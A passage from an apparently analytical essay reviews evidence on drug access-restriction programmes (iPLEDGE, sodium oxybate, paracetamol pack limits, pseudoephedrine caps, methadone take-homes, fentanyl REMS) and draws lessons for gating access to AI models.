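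Control in Brazil was looser, and in two of the three Brazilian cases mentioned earlier the woman had taken someone else's tablets. Even a strict registry would not have listed these two women, because the registered patient was another person. A strict programme can still reduce such accidents by limiting the number of tablets in people's homes and warning patients never to share them. Three cases are too few to give a rate, and they include only those that reached one service.

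### Isotretinoin: pregnancy rates before and after iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that no other treatment will. Like thalidomide, it endangers the embryo, but a large share of its patients are young women, so it is a much harder test of the same kind of access restriction.

The American programme, iPLEDGE, has run since 2006 and requires everyone from wholesaler to patient to register. A woman who could become pregnant has to use two forms of contraception, or commit to abstinence, from a month before treatment until a month after it. Every month she has a pregnancy test, and within a seven-day window her doctor has to confirm the result and the counselling, and she has to confirm her contraception, according to *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex*. Only then can the pharmacist get authorisation from the system to dispense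 the drug. Each authorisation covers at most 30 days' supply, with no refills, according to NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), a notice from the association of independent American pharmacists.

iPLEDGE replaced a programme called SMART, which had similar rules but left pharmacists to verify the pregnancy tests by hand. The change made little measurable difference. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, followed 8,344 women in a Californian health system over the two years before the change and the two years after it, and checked each pregnancy against the medical records. Exposed pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, which could easily be chance (P = 0.69).

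That is weak evidence of failure, though, because the study included only 29 exposed pregnancies. After adjustment, the best estimate was a 24% reduction in risk, with a 95% confidence interval from a 64% reduction to a 61% increase. With so few cases, iPLEDGE would have had to cut the risk by more than half for the result to be statistically significant. The study also compared two restriction programmes, so it roughly measures what the central computer check added to SMART, but not what would have happened with no programme at all.

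*US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events* (Tkachenko, Singer and colleagues, 2019) covers far more cases but relies on much poorer data. It uses the FDA's database of side-effect reports filed by doctors, patients and manufacturers, which recorded 6,740 pregnancies among women who took isotretinoin between 1997 and 2017. The annual number peaked at 768, or 0.65% of the women of childbearing potential, in 2006, the year iPLEDGE began. After 2011 it stayed between 218 and 310, according to the Harvard Gazette.

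A peak in the programme's first year could mean that iPLEDGE started badly, or that a new programme with its own pregnancy registry prompted people to report pregnancies that would earlier have gone unrecorded. The decline that followed is also hard to interpret, because teenage pregnancy was falling nationally and more women were using long-term and emergency contraception. According to an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Fetal exposure to isotretinoin still persists ‘at unacceptable levels’*, nobody can credit iPLEDGE with the fall. The reason the fall stopped is unclear too. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* puts the yearly rate after the first year at 0.3% to 0.5%.

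iPLEDGE recorded every authorised supply of isotretinoin and was supposed to document every pregnancy, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the FDA had neither published those records nor said whether it thought the programme had worked. Outside researchers had to judge it from side-effect reports and one health system's charts, which were weaker data.

Canada's programme asks for the same precautions as iPLEDGE, including written consent, two negative tests before treatment and two forms of contraception, but it is voluntary, so it gives a rough idea of how a milder arrangement performs. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports between 186 and 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses of treatment in four provinces, depending on how pregnancy was defined. That is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, and the Californian rate under iPLEDGE,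 2.67, is in the middle of that range. The two studies counted pregnancies differently and in different populations, so the comparison could miss a real advantage for iPLEDGE, though probably not a very large one.

One likely reason is that the gate controls the paperwork around contraception, not contraception itself. A doctor can verify a pregnancy test, but nobody can verify that a patient takes a pill every day or is abstinent when she says she is. In the Canadian study, no more than a third of the women were using oral contraceptives during treatment, although the programme called for two reliable methods. Stricter checks on tests and paperwork do little to change what patients do at home. A supplier of AI models would face the same problem if it carefully verified an applicant's stated purpose but could not tell what the applicant did with the answers.

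### The iPLEDGE failure of December 2021 and the looser rules

When supply depends on a central system, a fault in it stops supply to everyone. This happened with iPLEDGE in December 2021, according to the FDA's running log of announcements, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The company behind the existing pharmacy system had decided to stop supporting it, so the manufacturers had to move all user data to a new administrator's database. They planned a two-day break, on 11 and 12 December, when no pharmacy in the country could obtain an authorisation. Patients whose authorisation ran out that weekend had to collect their medicine by the Friday night or go back to their doctor and start again.

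The new system opened on 13 December with badly merged data, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in. They could get help only from a call centre, which could not handle the number of calls. The FDA proposed two temporary fixes, but the manufacturers' group said it could not carry out either quickly. Instead, it built a tool that let doctors email login links to their patients. By 14 January 2022, the group reported that most users had access again, but the FDA said significant work remained.

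None of those patients had failed a test or broken a rule. The FDA could require the registry, but the manufacturers owned it, so for a month the agency could only urge them publicly to fix it. Emergency arrangements, such as letting pharmacists dispense on a doctor's written confirmation, are useful only if they exist before the system fails.

The rules then loosened, partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic, during which the FDA had relaxed some requirements of these programmes. When that relaxation ended in 2023, the FDA decided not to enforce the rule that a specially certified laboratory must do each pregnancy test, because bringing it back might have cut patients off from the drug. An advisory committee had already met that March to consider the burden of the isotretinoin programme. Over 75% of its members voted to abolish the "19-day lockout", a compulsory wait for any woman who failed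 to collect her first prescription within seven days, and 73% voted to end monthly attestations. These figures come from the AAD, the dermatologists' association, which had campaigned for both changes.

In November 2023 the FDA ordered the manufacturers to make these changes permanent. Doctors may now let patients test themselves at home once treatment has started, though the tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. The changes also remove the lockout, and doctors need to document counselling only once for patients who cannot become pregnant. The FDA approved the final version on 9 February 2026, more than two years after its order. It was to take effect 180 days later, which would have been early August, but in June the National Community Pharmacists Association was telling pharmacists to prepare for 15 November.

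Patients can falsify the results of home pregnancy tests, so the FDA requires doctors to have procedures against this. A woman who badly wants her acne treated, and is sure that she isn't pregnant, may well send in a photograph of an old test. Unlike a clozapine patient, who gains nothing by faking a blood count, she may gain a month's treatment with isotretinoin. The contrast between patients who cooperate and AI users who try to cheat is therefore less sharp than it first appears. Drug regulators have some experience with users who try to get around controls, though only in mild and mostly well-meaning cases.

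The FDA also dropped iPLEDGE's aim of documenting the outcome of each pregnancy for the mother and the fetus, along with the related data collection. This spares doctors and patients some work at a distressing time, but iPLEDGE will produce less evidence about the harm it exists to prevent, just when home testing gives researchers a reason to check whether that harm has changed.

### Sodium oxybate: one substance under two laws

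The dose of sodium oxybate matters a great deal. The drug is the sodium salt of gamma-hydroxybutyrate (GHB), which the body also makes in small quantities. In people with narcolepsy, it improves night-time sleep, reduces daytime sleepiness and prevents cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. Patients start at 4.5 grams a night and may go up to 9 grams, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Current and Emerging Treatments for Narcolepsy Type 1*, and they take it in two portions because it wears off so fast. GHB is also used illicitly as a party drug called liquid ecstasy, and it is notorious for being used to sedate victims of sexual assault, according to *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of alcohol use disorder*.

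American law schedules GHB differently for its two uses. GHB itself is in Schedule I, the category for drugs with no accepted medical use, but the approved medicine, sodium oxybate, is in Schedule III, with drugs that any registered doctor may prescribe. This is the closest precedent among medicines for selling one AI model in two forms.

Prescribers of sodium oxybate must register and complete training, and a single central pharmacy sends the drug to every patient, as *A Practical Guide to the Therapy of Narcolepsy and Hypersomnia Syndromes* explains. Normally, a patient who got prescriptions from three doctors could take them to three pharmacies, none of which would know about the others. With sodium oxybate, all three prescriptions go to the same pharmacy, which can notice the repetition and limit the total. This solves the equivalent of an attacker opening ten accounts on an AI service.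 The drawback is dependence on one supplier, whose failure would stop treatment nationwide and which may also find the arrangement useful against competitors.

Capping the supply of sodium oxybate gives only limited protection, because the useful and harmful amounts are close together. In *Once-nightly sodium oxybate (FT218) in the treatment of narcolepsy*, a letter to a medical journal, the manufacturer Jazz says that the benefits and side effects both rise with the total daily amount. Jazz had a commercial interest in this point, because it was disputing a rival's claims for a once-nightly version. If Jazz is right, the drug lacks the wide safety margin that makes paracetamol easy to cap. A patient taking 9 grams a night needs 270 grams a month, equal to 60 nights at the starting dose. The central pharmacy can prevent hoarding across several prescriptions, but any cap high enough to treat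 the patient leaves enough in the home to poison someone.

Reports of abuse and diversion are the natural measure of how well the restrictions on sodium oxybate work, but even a count close to zero would be hard to interpret. People who want GHB can buy it illicitly, or take gamma-butyrolactone or 1,4-butanediol, which the body converts into GHB. With such easy substitutes, few people would bother to defraud a pharmacy that has every customer's name on file. Very little diversion could therefore mean that the restrictions work very well, or that hardly anyone has tried to get around them. The same would apply to a restricted AI model once a rival offers an unrestricted equivalent.

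### People and comparisons that registries leave out

A registry that works properly includes everyone who takes the drug. This gives an exact count of patients, which few other kinds of medical study can match, but leaves no one outside the registry to compare them with. Researchers have to use comparison data from an earlier decade, an earlier programme or another country. Comparing patients with users of other medicines would often make the restrictions look more effective than they are. For example, a woman who hopes to have a baby next year will choose a different acne treatment whatever the rules are, so isotretinoin users would have fewer pregnancies than other acne patients even without iPLEDGE.

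Regulators could create fair comparisons by changing rules in stages. The FDA ended the clozapine programme everywhere on the same day. If it had ended the programme in some states a year before the others, researchers could have compared blood tests, infections, suicides and new prescriptions between the two groups. Randomly choosing which clinics moved to less frequent testing would have given an even more reliable comparison. An AI company that widens access in stages can make similar comparisons. But if it always admits the most trustworthy applicants first, the comparison will be less fair because the earlier and later groups will differ in more than their date of access.

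A registry omits people who never entered it, such as patients whose doctors never suggested clozapine because of the paperwork, and the women in Brazil who took another person's thalidomide. Counting harm only among registered users therefore misses both the harm the restriction causes by keeping patients off the drug and the harm from supplies that reach unregistered people. Finding these people requires other records, such as death certificates, birth-defect registers or prescription data for everyone with the same diagnosis.

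An AI company's verification programme resembles a drug registry kept by the manufacturer. The company can count its approved organisations and the requests that its monitoring flags. Its records will not include a hospital that needed help with its software but gave up on the application form, or a victim of someone who borrowed an approved user's login. If the company then reports how many attacks the programme has prevented, it will have to estimate how many would have happened without it, as Honigfeld and colleagues did. It would help if the company published that estimate and its method before it starts counting.

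## Before-and-after studies: paracetamol, pseudoephedrine and methadone

When a rule changes on a known date, researchers can compare the same population before and after the change, a comparison that a registry lacks. Three such changes involved quantity limits. The United Kingdom reduced paracetamol pack sizes in 1998, American states began to cap pseudoephedrine sales in 2004, and American clinics began letting methadone patients take home up to four weeks of doses in 2020.

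### How an interrupted time series works

The usual method is an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a line to the figures from before the change, extend it past the date of the change, and measure how far the later figures depart from it. Suppose poisonings rise by one a month and reach 100 when a new rule starts, then drop at once to 90 and stay there. A year later they would have reached 112 on the old trend, so the estimated effect by then is 22 fewer poisonings a month. Comparing the average for the year before (about 94) with the average for the year after (90) would show a drop of only four.

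Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a standard equation for this, which they corrected in a corrigendum (2020):

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*X* + *b*₃(*t* − *t*₀)*X*

Here *Y* is the number of poisonings in month *t*, the rule starts in month *t*₀, and *X* is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. The starting level is *b*₀, the trend before the rule is *b*₁, the sudden change when the rule starts is *b*₂, and the change in trend is *b*₃. In the example, *b*₂ is −10 and *b*₃ is −1, so twelve months after the rule starts there are 22 fewer poisonings a month than the old trend predicts. If the rule starts in month 60 and the last term counts months from the start of the series instead of from *t*₀, the same data give a *b*₂ of +50, which a careless reader would report as a large rise.

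Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call the method arguably the "next best" when a randomised trial is impossible. Its weakness is that the extended line is a guess about what would have happened without the rule. If something else changed at about the same time, the rule's estimated effect includes the effect of that change too. An abrupt change on the date the rule took effect is therefore more convincing than a gradual one, because few other causes start on a particular day.

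### Paracetamol: smaller packs for everyone

In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Shops did not vet buyers, record their names or monitor how the tablets were used. One reason for the limit, according to *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013), was that many people in hospital after an overdose said they had impulsively taken tablets they already had at home.

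Hawton and colleagues analysed deaths in England and Wales over 23 quarters before the law and 45 after it. They counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in which paracetamol was the only drug. After the law there were on average 17 fewer such deaths a quarter (95% confidence interval 9 to 25) than expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 43%. Over 45 quarters that comes to 765 fewer deaths, with a range of about 400 to 1,100. That total includes deaths that would have occurred only if the earlier upward trend had continued. When Hawton and colleagues assumed instead that deaths would have stayed level, the reduction was 35%.

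The evidence on liver damage is weaker. Registrations for a liver transplant after paracetamol poisoning were 61% below the number expected from the earlier trend, but the fall was not statistically significant if numbers were assumed to have otherwise stayed level. The number of transplants did not fall significantly under either assumption. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a recent Scottish study, repeats the 61% figure without these qualifications and credits the law with reducing both deaths and transplants by that amount.

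### Whether the smaller packs caused the fall in deaths

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed had already argued in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (2007) that the fall might be a coincidence. They too found a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths, of 2.69 per million people a year, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. The paracetamol death rate had peaked in 1997, the year before the law.

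Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the pack limits also applied to aspirin, so a successful law would reduce aspirin deaths too. Antidepressant deaths probably fell because doctors were switching to newer drugs that are less toxic in overdose. They added that Morgan and colleagues had failed to rule out chance, which does not show that the law did nothing. Gunnell was not neutral, since he later co-wrote the 2013 study with Hawton and others, one of whom worked for the regulator responsible for the pack limits.

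The 2013 study partly answers the objection. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25% after the law, but without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. That adjustment relies mainly on how the two death counts moved together from quarter to quarter, so it may not remove a slow decline that they share. As a cruder check, if paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, the law accounts for a further fall of about 24%, or roughly 320 deaths over the eleven years. This probably understates the law's effect, because some of the fall in other deaths had causes that did not affect paracetamol, such as the safer antidepressants.

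The timing remains a problem because manufacturers began to change their packs in January 1998, nine months before they had to. When Hawton and colleagues moved the start date back to January, deaths were still significantly lower afterwards, but the analysis no longer showed a sudden drop. Either a gradual introduction of smaller packs or a decline that had already begun would produce that pattern. Two Scottish studies found no effect.

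Data on what people did provide more persuasive support. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports that Oxford's hospital saw 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year before the law and 602 a year after it. The same team had earlier found that people took fewer tablets per overdose once the packs shrank. So about as many people overdosed as before, but they took less of the drug, which is how a quantity limit should work when the harm depends on the dose. Other studies suggest that the number of overdoses also fell. According to *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews, five out of six early studies found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31%.

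Gunnell and colleagues also interviewed 60 people who had survived larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and 53% had used tablets already in the house. Almost all said that smaller packs would not have stopped them from overdosing. This is consistent with the mortality figures, because the limit affects how many tablets people have within reach, not whether they decide to overdose.

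Some people did plan around the limit. Ten of the 60 had tried to buy more than 32 tablets at once, and four had succeeded. Nine knew about the limit and had split their purchases. Weak enforcement may have led to deaths. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which 46% of people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the intent of the law or the voluntary sales guidance.

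A lower limit on pack size does not necessarily reduce the number of tablets people take in an overdose. Ireland introduced packs of 24 and 12 tablets in 2001, three quarters or less of the British sizes. Gunnell and colleagues compared about 4,900 overdoses in English hospitals with 3,500 in Irish ones and found no significant difference in the typical number of tablets. In both countries, the numbers clustered at the local pack sizes and their multiples, but Irish patients used more packs. Perhaps Irish shops followed the sales rules less strictly, or people bought packs more often and kept more at home. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because nobody had sales figures for the two countries.

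### Pseudoephedrine: fewer laboratories and the same drug use

The American limits on pseudoephedrine were stricter and were aimed at people who set out to break the law. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine or its relative ephedrine, the key raw materials for methamphetamine. Most capped purchases at 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. They also made shops keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most required buyers to show identification. Twenty-four states required a log of purchasers to stop people getting round the cap by buying repeatedly. In 2006 the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended similar rules to the whole country, including the 9-gram monthly cap that *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes.

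Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could use a stronger design called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in states that had just introduced a law with the change over the same months in states that had not. This cancels out anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a national police campaign.

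By 2007, police were finding less than half as many methamphetamine laboratories as before 2004, but the decline had begun before most of the pseudoephedrine laws, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect. Dobkin and colleagues attribute a 36% reduction in the number of laboratories found to the laws, and estimate that a state's total production capacity fell by 26%. The effect on laboratory numbers was clearest among small and medium-sized laboratories and was not statistically significant for the largest.

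These figures count only laboratories that the police discovered, so if the purchase logs helped the police find more of the remaining laboratories, the true reduction was larger than measured. Several national chains announced that they would apply the restrictions in all their shops from about August 2005, even in states that had no law yet. This would make the laws look less effective than they were, so Dobkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 22 states that had acted before then, and got similar results.

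The laws seem to have had little effect on users of the drug. Methamphetamine cost about $49 a gram before the laws, and the estimated change in price was under $3 in every version of the analysis. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines did not change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth. Positive tests among hospital patients and arrests for possession or sale did not change measurably either.

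The most likely explanation is displacement, in which a restriction in one place moves supply to another without reducing the total. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that small domestic laboratories made only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004, and that most of the rest probably came from Mexico. Dobkin and colleagues cite a government estimate that the share from large laboratories, mainly in Mexico, fell from 80% to 65% just before the state laws and then returned to 80%. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the south-western border rose by 19% and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. All these figures depend partly on how hard the police searched, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

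If the laws removed 26% of the output of laboratories that supplied 35% of the market, they removed roughly 9% of the national supply, so foreign producers had little to replace. The workplace tests could barely have detected a fall of that size even if nobody had replaced the lost supply. The tests also show only whether someone has taken the drug in the past few days, so a regular user who cut down by half would usually still test positive.

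Displacement had happened before within the United States. From 1988 Congress restricted methamphetamine's raw materials in stages, first bulk powder, then ephedrine tablets and large retail sales. After each law, producers switched to whatever it had left unregulated. By the early 2000s that meant ordinary cold medicines in blister packs, which the laws of 1996 and 2000 had exempted. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* describes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that laboratory incidents had begun to rise again even with caps on cold medicines. This was partly because of "smurfing", in which several people each buy a legal amount and pool it. It is the same problem as pooled accounts, except that real accomplices make the purchases instead of one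 person using false names.

Dobkin and colleagues still consider the fall in the number of laboratories a success, because making methamphetamine at home can start fires and leaves toxic waste. They did not estimate how much the laws burdened people who only wanted to treat a cold.

### Methadone: a month of doses at home

Methadone is an opioid that relieves withdrawal and cravings in people addicted to heroin or fentanyl. It lowers their risk of a fatal overdose, but taking too much methadone can also be fatal. In the United States, only federally certified clinics may dispense it for addiction. Before 2020, most patients had to go to the clinic five or six days a week to take a dose while staff watched.

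On 16 March 2020, to reduce the spread of Covid-19, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) allowed clinics to send stable patients home with up to 28 days of methadone, and less stable patients with up to 14. Each state had to agree to the change. Patients still had to enrol at a certified clinic, so the change relaxed the quantity limit and the monitoring but kept the vetting.

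Deaths involving methadone rose sharply the next month, April 2020. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* (Harris, Long and colleagues, 2023) puts the jump at 115 deaths a month. Deaths had been falling by just over one a month before the change and fell by about three a month after the jump, although the difference between the two trends could be due to chance.

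Researchers interpret this pattern in opposite ways. Kleinman and Sanches compared the twelve months before March 2020 with the twelve months after, found 39% more deaths, and warned against making the change permanent. Jones and colleagues looked at the share of all overdose deaths that involved methadone, found similar trends before and after, and supported keeping the change. Harris and colleagues argue that Kleinman and Sanches mistook the effect of the pandemic for the effect of the policy, since deaths from other drugs and from alcohol jumped at the same time. They also criticise Jones and colleagues for comparing methadone deaths with other overdose deaths, because the two did not rise and fall together before the pandemic. These criticisms are in some tension, because if other overdoses are a poor guide to methadone deaths, their jump in April is weaker evidence that the pandemic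 caused both increases.

A better argument for blaming the pandemic is that few patients would have had a large supply at home for most of April. Harris and colleagues expected even the quickest clinics to take four to six weeks to put the policy into practice.

An interrupted time series cannot separate the effects of two causes that begin in the same month, but a comparison between states might. *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality* (Harris, 2024) compared 42 jurisdictions that allowed the larger supplies with three states that refused (Hawaii, Montana and Wisconsin). Deaths jumped by 51% in both groups. This is weak evidence that the policy was harmless, because the three states together had only about five methadone deaths a month. Their increase was 2.6 deaths, with a confidence interval that runs from a small fall to more than a doubling of deaths.

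Harris also reports that deaths later fell faster in the states that allowed the larger supplies, by 2.3 a month compared with 0.1 in the three that refused. This is mostly because the first group had far more deaths to begin with. As a share of deaths just after the jump, the monthly fall was about 0.8% in the first group and 1.5% in the second. The paper also attributes 53 extra deaths a month to the policy, which points the other way but has the same problem. An equal percentage rise in both groups would produce many more extra deaths in 42 jurisdictions than in three small ones.

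Some states later went back to the old rules, at times that did not coincide with the start of the pandemic. *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* (Roy, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them (Ohio, Indiana and Florida) with 16 states that kept the larger supplies. If take-home doses were killing people, deaths should have fallen in the states that went back. After adjustment for other overdoses, the estimated change was a fall of 0.01 deaths per 100,000 people per quarter, with an interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.11.

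Roy and colleagues conclude that the larger supplies are safe at the population level, but they concede that the study might miss small effects. It might also miss fairly large ones. The United States had 14,529 methadone-involved deaths between January 2018 and June 2022, or about 0.24 per 100,000 people per quarter. The study could not rule out a fall of 0.13, which is about half that rate.

National figures can also hide differences between groups. Harris and colleagues found that the trend turned downwards among Black and Hispanic men, but they had not predicted this and treat it as exploratory. *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* reports that, after the change, deaths fell in the centres of large cities and rose in rural counties with small towns. Death certificates do not record where the methadone came from, and some of it would have been prescribed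 for pain or diverted.

Methadone deaths do not measure the main possible benefit of larger take-home supplies, which is that more patients stay in treatment. If a patient quits because of the daily journey to the clinic and then dies of a fentanyl overdose, that death is not counted as a methadone death. Methadone deaths were only 3.6% of all overdose deaths in the period. The evidence on retention is more limited. Roy and colleagues cite a review by Krawczyk and colleagues that linked larger supplies to a lower chance of dropping out, but clinics give the most doses to their most stable patients, who were more likely to stay anyway.

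In February 2024 SAMHSA made the larger supplies permanent, a year before the FDA announced that it would stop enforcing the clozapine programme. States and clinics can still refuse to allow them. Harris lists five states, including Ohio, that have withdrawn permission, although Roy and colleagues note that Ohio had already reversed its decision once.

### Why the same kind of limit gave different results

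The paracetamol limit probably did more to reduce the harm it was meant to prevent than the pseudoephedrine limit did, even though only the pseudoephedrine limit came with identity checks and purchase logs. Someone who acts on impulse mostly uses what is in the house, so a smaller pack can help without anyone knowing who bought it. A methamphetamine producer has time to recruit other buyers, and customers can switch to a supplier in another country. This fits the prediction that restrictions reduce impulsive harm permanently but deliberate harm only until people adapt. Paracetamol deaths stayed below the old trend for eleven years, while methamphetamine laboratory incidents were rising again within a decade. However, these are only two products, and they differ in many other ways.

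On this evidence, a usage cap for ordinary AI accounts might prevent some harm by careless or impulsive users, but an organised group would spread its work over many accounts or move to an open-weight model. Pushing the group to another model could still be worthwhile if that model were much less capable, just as it was worth getting laboratories out of people's homes. But the company would need to measure harm as well as activity on its own service, because the number of banned accounts could fall without any fall in harm. Dobkin and colleagues found a 36% drop in laboratories, but people were taking as much methamphetamine as before.

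Measuring the harm from AI misuse with an interrupted time series would be hard. Hawton and colleagues had nearly six years of comparable death records from before the law, and a paracetamol tablet was the same in 2009 as in 1993. But AI models improve so quickly that last year's trend in misuse is a poor guide to what would have happened this year without a new restriction.

The methadone studies examined a limit that regulators loosened for patients the clinics already knew. Staff had seen most of them almost every day and could give a stable patient twice as many doses as a less stable one. No study has clearly shown that loosening the limit caused deaths, but none was precise enough to rule out a moderate increase. An AI company could similarly raise an approved organisation's allowance as its record of safe use grows. But good behaviour is weaker evidence about an AI user than about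 a methadone patient, because an attacker might use a model harmlessly for a year to earn a higher limit, while a patient has little reason to feign months of stability in order to hurt a stranger.

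## Audits and covert purchases: fentanyl, radioactive sources and synthetic DNA

A supplier's own records show how many applicants it approved and refused, but not how many harmful ones it approved by mistake. To find those applicants, auditors can compare the supplier's records with data that others collected for another purpose, such as insurance claims, or send investigators who pose as customers.

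### Fast-acting fentanyl

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) medicines are lozenges, tablets and sprays that people absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. They treat breakthrough pain, the short, severe bursts that cancer patients can feel even while taking opioids around the clock. Those patients are tolerant to opioids, which the FDA's *Questions and Answers* on these products defines as having taken 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or its equivalent, for at least a week. A few hundred micrograms of fentanyl can stop the breathing of someone without that tolerance, so safety depends heavily on choosing the right patients.

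The FDA had tried a milder programme first (FDA, 2018). In 1998 it approved Actiq, a raspberry-flavoured lozenge on a stick, on condition that the manufacturer educated doctors and patients and used child-resistant packaging. By 2008 the evidence suggested that neither this programme nor a similar one for a tablet called Fentora had worked. More and more patients without opioid tolerance were getting Fentora, and there were reports of deaths among people taking these drugs for migraine or back pain. The FDA's advisers recommended registering doctors and patients, and a REMS for the whole class of products began in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to enrol and sign an agreement with their doctor, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies.

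### Thousands of unsuitable patients and no recorded violations

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme, some obtained only on appeal. The manufacturers ran the programme jointly and sent the FDA regular assessments, which relied heavily on surveys. After a year, 87% of the prescribers surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not have these drugs, well above the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to treat as adequate.

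The surveys were weak evidence even of what doctors knew. The manufacturers paid each prescriber $125 to take part and closed each survey after about 300 responses, and over five years only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted had answered before the cut-off. Even perfect evidence of what doctors knew would not have shown that they followed the rules. In the fourth-year survey, 34% of prescribers said they gave the drugs to patients with chronic non-cancer pain, a use the FDA had not approved. Their reasons were mostly that the drugs worked well or fast, or that other drugs had failed, so more training would not have changed their minds.

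In 2015 the FDA asked the manufacturers to look at insurance claims, which record the other opioids that each patient has collected. Of 25,322 patients who received the products, 12,916 (51%) had not been taking enough opioids beforehand to count as tolerant. A more detailed analysis a year later found a share of between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product. The manufacturers' system for detecting violations, which relied on the programme's own records and on voluntary reports, recorded no prescriptions to patients without tolerance from the second annual assessment onwards. Rollman and colleagues found no report that the programme had ever expelled a prescriber for inappropriate prescribing.

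### How many patients really lacked tolerance

Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance*, found that 36% of 2,440 new courses of fast-acting fentanyl between 2007 and 2016 went to patients with no evidence of opioid tolerance in their insurance claims. That share fell by about 18 percentage points over the decade. Claims may exaggerate the problem, because they miss opioids that a patient paid for in cash or through another insurer. The researchers expected medical records to fill some of these gaps, but the records added little.

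Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, provides data for a more favourable estimate. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) analysed these data as an interrupted time series in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing*. Before the REMS, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. When the REMS began, that share fell by 22.5% of its previous level, then by about 2% a month. At that rate it would have been near 12% by the end of 2014, far below the manufacturers' 51%.

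Much of the gap may come from different definitions of tolerance. The manufacturers' analysis required seven continuous days of opioids immediately before the fentanyl. Fleischman and colleagues also accepted patients whose average dose was high enough over a longer period, up to 90 days. A patient who had stopped taking opioids a few weeks earlier could therefore count as tolerant in their study but not in the manufacturers' analysis, and might be in danger. The true share is uncertain, but it is above zero under any plausible definition. The REMS probably also did some good, which the 51% figure alone doesn't show.

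That benefit was limited, however. Total prescribing to Medicare patients fell by 27% when the programme began, but it began rising again about a year later and returned to its old level, although fewer doctors were prescribing. Over the study period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and in the main analysis that share did not change significantly when the programme began.

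### What the FDA knew and what it changed

The FDA's first change loosened the programme. After the first annual report, doctors and manufacturers complained that the enrolment form restricted clinical judgement by requiring the doctor to state "My patient is opioid tolerant". The FDA replaced this with a statement that the doctor understood the definition of tolerance, which any trained doctor could truthfully sign even if the patient was not opioid tolerant.

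In August 2014 the FDA asked the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance, and a year later it asked for the claims analysis. It received the 51% figure in December 2015 and requested more detail in November 2016. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives" and requested further analysis. Alexander, one of Rollman's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the FDA and the manufacturers had "overly relied on surveys" and missed chances to revise the programme.

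The FDA announced stricter rules in March 2019, a month after the study appeared (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*). An advisory committee had already called for a stronger programme the previous August, so the study can't have been the only reason. The final version took effect in March 2021, more than five years after the 51% figure. Prescribers now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and the pharmacy had to check it before dispensing, for example against a state database of prescriptions. The programme also gained a patient registry to help monitor abuse and overdose. These changes brought it closer to the clozapine programme, in which a pharmacist needed a blood result before dispensing tablets.

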